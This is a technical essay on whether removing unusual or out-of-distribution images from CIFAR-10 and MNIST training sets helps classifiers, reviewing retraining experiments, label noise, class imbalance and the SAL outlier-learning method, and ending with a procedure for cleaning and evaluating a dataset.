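Some images that are hard to learn also look abnormal. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, found that the hardest CIFAR-10 images lie at the edges of their classes in feature space, mixed with images of other classes. Yet hard images can be almost as useful for training as easy ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained ordinary networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 77.6% accuracy with the hardest images and 78.5% with the easiest.

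### Narrower data and uneven classes

Removing unusual images also removes natural examples of mild deformation. Suppose the slant of MNIST digits follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and a filter removes every digit that leans more than 15 degrees from the average, which is 13% of the training set. This removes all of the roughly 2,700 digits that lean more than 20 degrees from the average, so a new network has less data about digits rotated that far. Mu and Gilmer's results on shifted digits suggest that this could matter, since their network classified shifted digits poorly until it was trained on some.

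Repeating the process makes it worse. Even a good data set always has a most unusual 5%, and removing the most unusual 5% of what remains ten times leaves only about 60% of the images.

Some classes will also lose more images than others. Suppose cats score one standard deviation higher on average than the other CIFAR-10 classes. A threshold that removes 5% of every other class will remove 26% of the cats, or about 1,300 of 5,000. Cats then make up 8% of the training set instead of 10%, and the remaining cats are the most typical ones.

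In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found a severe case of this in data pruning, which shrinks a training set by keeping only the images a score rates most useful. Pruning with one score, based on how much a network's predictions fluctuate during training, removed entire classes when it cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size. It tended to remove the most images from the classes that were already hardest, while average accuracy still looked good. The researchers instead set a quota of images to keep in each class, larger for classes with more errors on held-out images, and removed the rest at random. This made accuracy more even across classes than training on the full set did.

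### Experiments that retrain the classifier

The most direct tests on CIFAR-10 use adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed the images to which cross-fitted networks gave the lowest probability for the *labelled* class. They also tried a version of Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues ranked images by how often a network misclassified them during training. The accuracies below are for retrained networks, on clean test images and on adversarially altered ones:

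| Study | Images removed | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | None | 84.3% | 48.4% |
| | 200 (0.4%), by probability | 82.1% | 47.1% |
| | 500 (1%), by probability | 84.5% | 49.7% |
| | 200 (0.4%), by Mahalanobis | 81.9% | 43.9% |
| | 500 (1%), by Mahalanobis | 83.8% | 49.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| | 10,000 hardest (20%) | 84.7% | 53.4% |
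| | 10,000 easiest (20%) | 87.3% | 49.7% |

Removing 500 images by probability improved adversarial accuracy by 1.3 points, but removing 200 made both clean and adversarial accuracy worse. Chance doesn't easily explain such erratic results, because repeated runs without removal had standard deviations of only 0.16 points for clean accuracy and 0.54 for adversarial accuracy. The 1.3-point gain is still weak evidence that cleaning helps, because it came from the best of six settings and Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not compare it with removing 500 images at random.

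Lee and colleagues found a clearer trade-off when they removed the hardest images, which improved adversarial accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest images did not lower clean accuracy. They also report that ordinary networks improved when trained without the hard images after epoch 100, but by then the networks had already learned from those images.

Adversarial changes are very different from blur or ordinary noise, so we can't infer from these results how cleaning affects accuracy on deformed images. There seems to be no published experiment that deletes CIFAR-10 training images by an OOD score, retrains the classifier, and reports its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. There are no retraining tests of any kind for SAGE, and there seem to be none for deleting MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images by energy, likelihood or reconstruction error.

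MNIST and CIFAR-10 are so redundant that unchanged accuracy on clean images is also weak evidence that a filter works. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) gives a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.6% for the full training set, 95.2% after removing a random 10% and 94.0% after removing a random 40%. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) removed about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with negligible loss. They used their scores to remove the *easiest* images first, which was only about 2 points better than random removal on CIFAR-10 and less than that on MNIST.

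### Wrong labels and corrupted pictures

Cleaning helps when many labels are wrong. Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training images random labels. Accuracy rose when they removed images starting with the hardest to learn, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 one of their scores did about as well as an ideal ranking that put the mislabeled images first. In *HyperCore* (2025), 10% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, and training on a selected subset of at least 40% of the images gave better accuracy than training on all of them.

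Most OOD scores don't use the label. If someone labels a sharp photograph of a frog "cat", it is still an ordinary image of a frog, so MSP, energy and reconstruction error should rate it as normal. The score that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used can catch this error because it uses the probability of "cat". Its good results on wrong labels are therefore no reason to expect SAGE or energy to clean a data set well.

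Deleting corrupted images has been less successful. In *Spanning Training Progress* (2023), a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images had noise, fog, motion blur, lower resolution or a covered patch. A network trained on all the images reached 75.3% accuracy. Removing 30% of the images lowered accuracy to 73.8% with the better of two standard pruning scores and to 71.3% with random removal. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) reports 73.7% accuracy after training on a full set with 30% of its images corrupted, and 73.6% after removing 30% of the set.

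A filter designed to remove only the corrupted images might help more than these methods, which were not built for that. The possible gain looks small, though, because the corrupted images still have correct labels and a network can learn from them. In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), raising the corrupted share from 20% to 30% lowered accuracy after training on the full set only from 75.5% to 73.8%.

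### SAL keeps the training set and filters something else

A more promising use of filtering is to find outliers to learn from. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start with a trusted labelled set and a separate pile of unlabelled images, which a deployed system might collect at no cost. The pile mixes normal images with images of unknown classes. Their method, SAL (separate and learn), has four steps:

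1. Train a classifier on the labelled images, and compute $\bar\nabla$, the average gradient of its loss with respect to its weights.
2. For each unlabelled image, compute the gradient $\nabla_i$ using the classifier's own prediction as the label. Find the direction $v$ along which the differences $\nabla_i - \bar\nabla$ are largest overall, and score each image by $\tau_i = \langle \nabla_i - \bar\nabla,\, v\rangle^2$.
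3. Choose a threshold that, say, 95% of the labelled images fall below. Unlabelled images above it become candidate outliers.
4. Train a detector to separate the labelled images from the candidates, while still training the classifier on the labelled images.

The gradient measures how training on an image would change the network's weights. Normal images should change them in much the same way as the labelled images did, while outliers should change them differently. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from an unlabelled mixture.

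No labelled image leaves the training set, so the classifier keeps all its rare examples. Mistakes in filtering also do less damage. Suppose the pile has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are outliers. If the filter catches 90% of the outliers and wrongly flags 5% of the normal images, a third of the 1,350 candidates are normal. If those normal images were a random sample, making up a share $\varepsilon$ of the candidates, an ideal detector would rank images by

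$$\frac{p_{in}}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{out} + \varepsilon\, p_{in}} = \frac{r}{(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon r}, \qquad r = \frac{p_{in}}{p_{out}},$$

where $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the probability densities of normal images and outliers. This always rises with $r$, so the ranking, and with it the AUROC, would be the same as with perfectly filtered outliers. In practice the wrongly flagged images will tend to be the unusual ones, so SAL can still learn to reject rare normal images. The labelled set contains some of these too, which should limit the harm.

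SAL also depends on the pile resembling the data the system will receive later. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a detector of this kind is optimal if the outliers in training and in use come from the same source, but there is no such guarantee for other outliers. The detector may learn little about blur from a pile full of unfamiliar objects. If the pile contains many blurred photographs of known classes, the detector may learn to reject those, which is useful only if the operator wants blur flagged.

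### How to clean a training set and check the result

A test set should be set aside before any scoring and keep all its images, including the odd ones, because filtering it would inflate accuracy. A separate validation set is needed to choose how many training images to remove.

The next step is to find near-duplicates and keep each group in the same cross-fitting fold, so that no image is scored by a model trained on a near-copy of it. Duplicates can distort the scores badly. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) copied every CIFAR-10 image ten times and then used a common difficulty score to choose 25,000 training images. Accuracy was 31%, compared with 95% without the copies, at least partly because 25,000 copies may include only about 2,500 different pictures.

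The next step is to compute cross-fitted scores, preferably over several random splits, since a single network's scores can be erratic. If the set may contain many deformed images, it is better to fit the detector on a smaller set that people have checked, as SAL does with its labelled images.

People should look at the flagged images before deleting any, so that they can correct wrong labels, remove unreadable pictures and keep rare but valid ones. Counting the flagged images in each class will show whether the filter mostly flags cats. Doubtful images don't have to be deleted. Lee and colleagues, for example, keep hard images but train the network to be less certain about them, in proportion to their difficulty.

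The last step is to train networks on three versions of the data: the full set, the cleaned set, and a set with the same number of images removed from each class at random. If the cleaned set does no better than the random one, the score has not identified harmful images. If it beats the random set but not the full one, as the better pruning score did on corrupted CIFAR-100, deleting images still hasn't improved accuracy. Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Szyc and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.31 points between seeds, and at that level each version needs about 20 runs for a difference of 0.2 points to be twice its standard error.

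The comparison should include accuracy for each class and for each CIFAR-10-C corruption at each severity level. A narrower training set is most likely to do harm on mildly deformed images, and a test on clean photographs alone could easily fail to show it.
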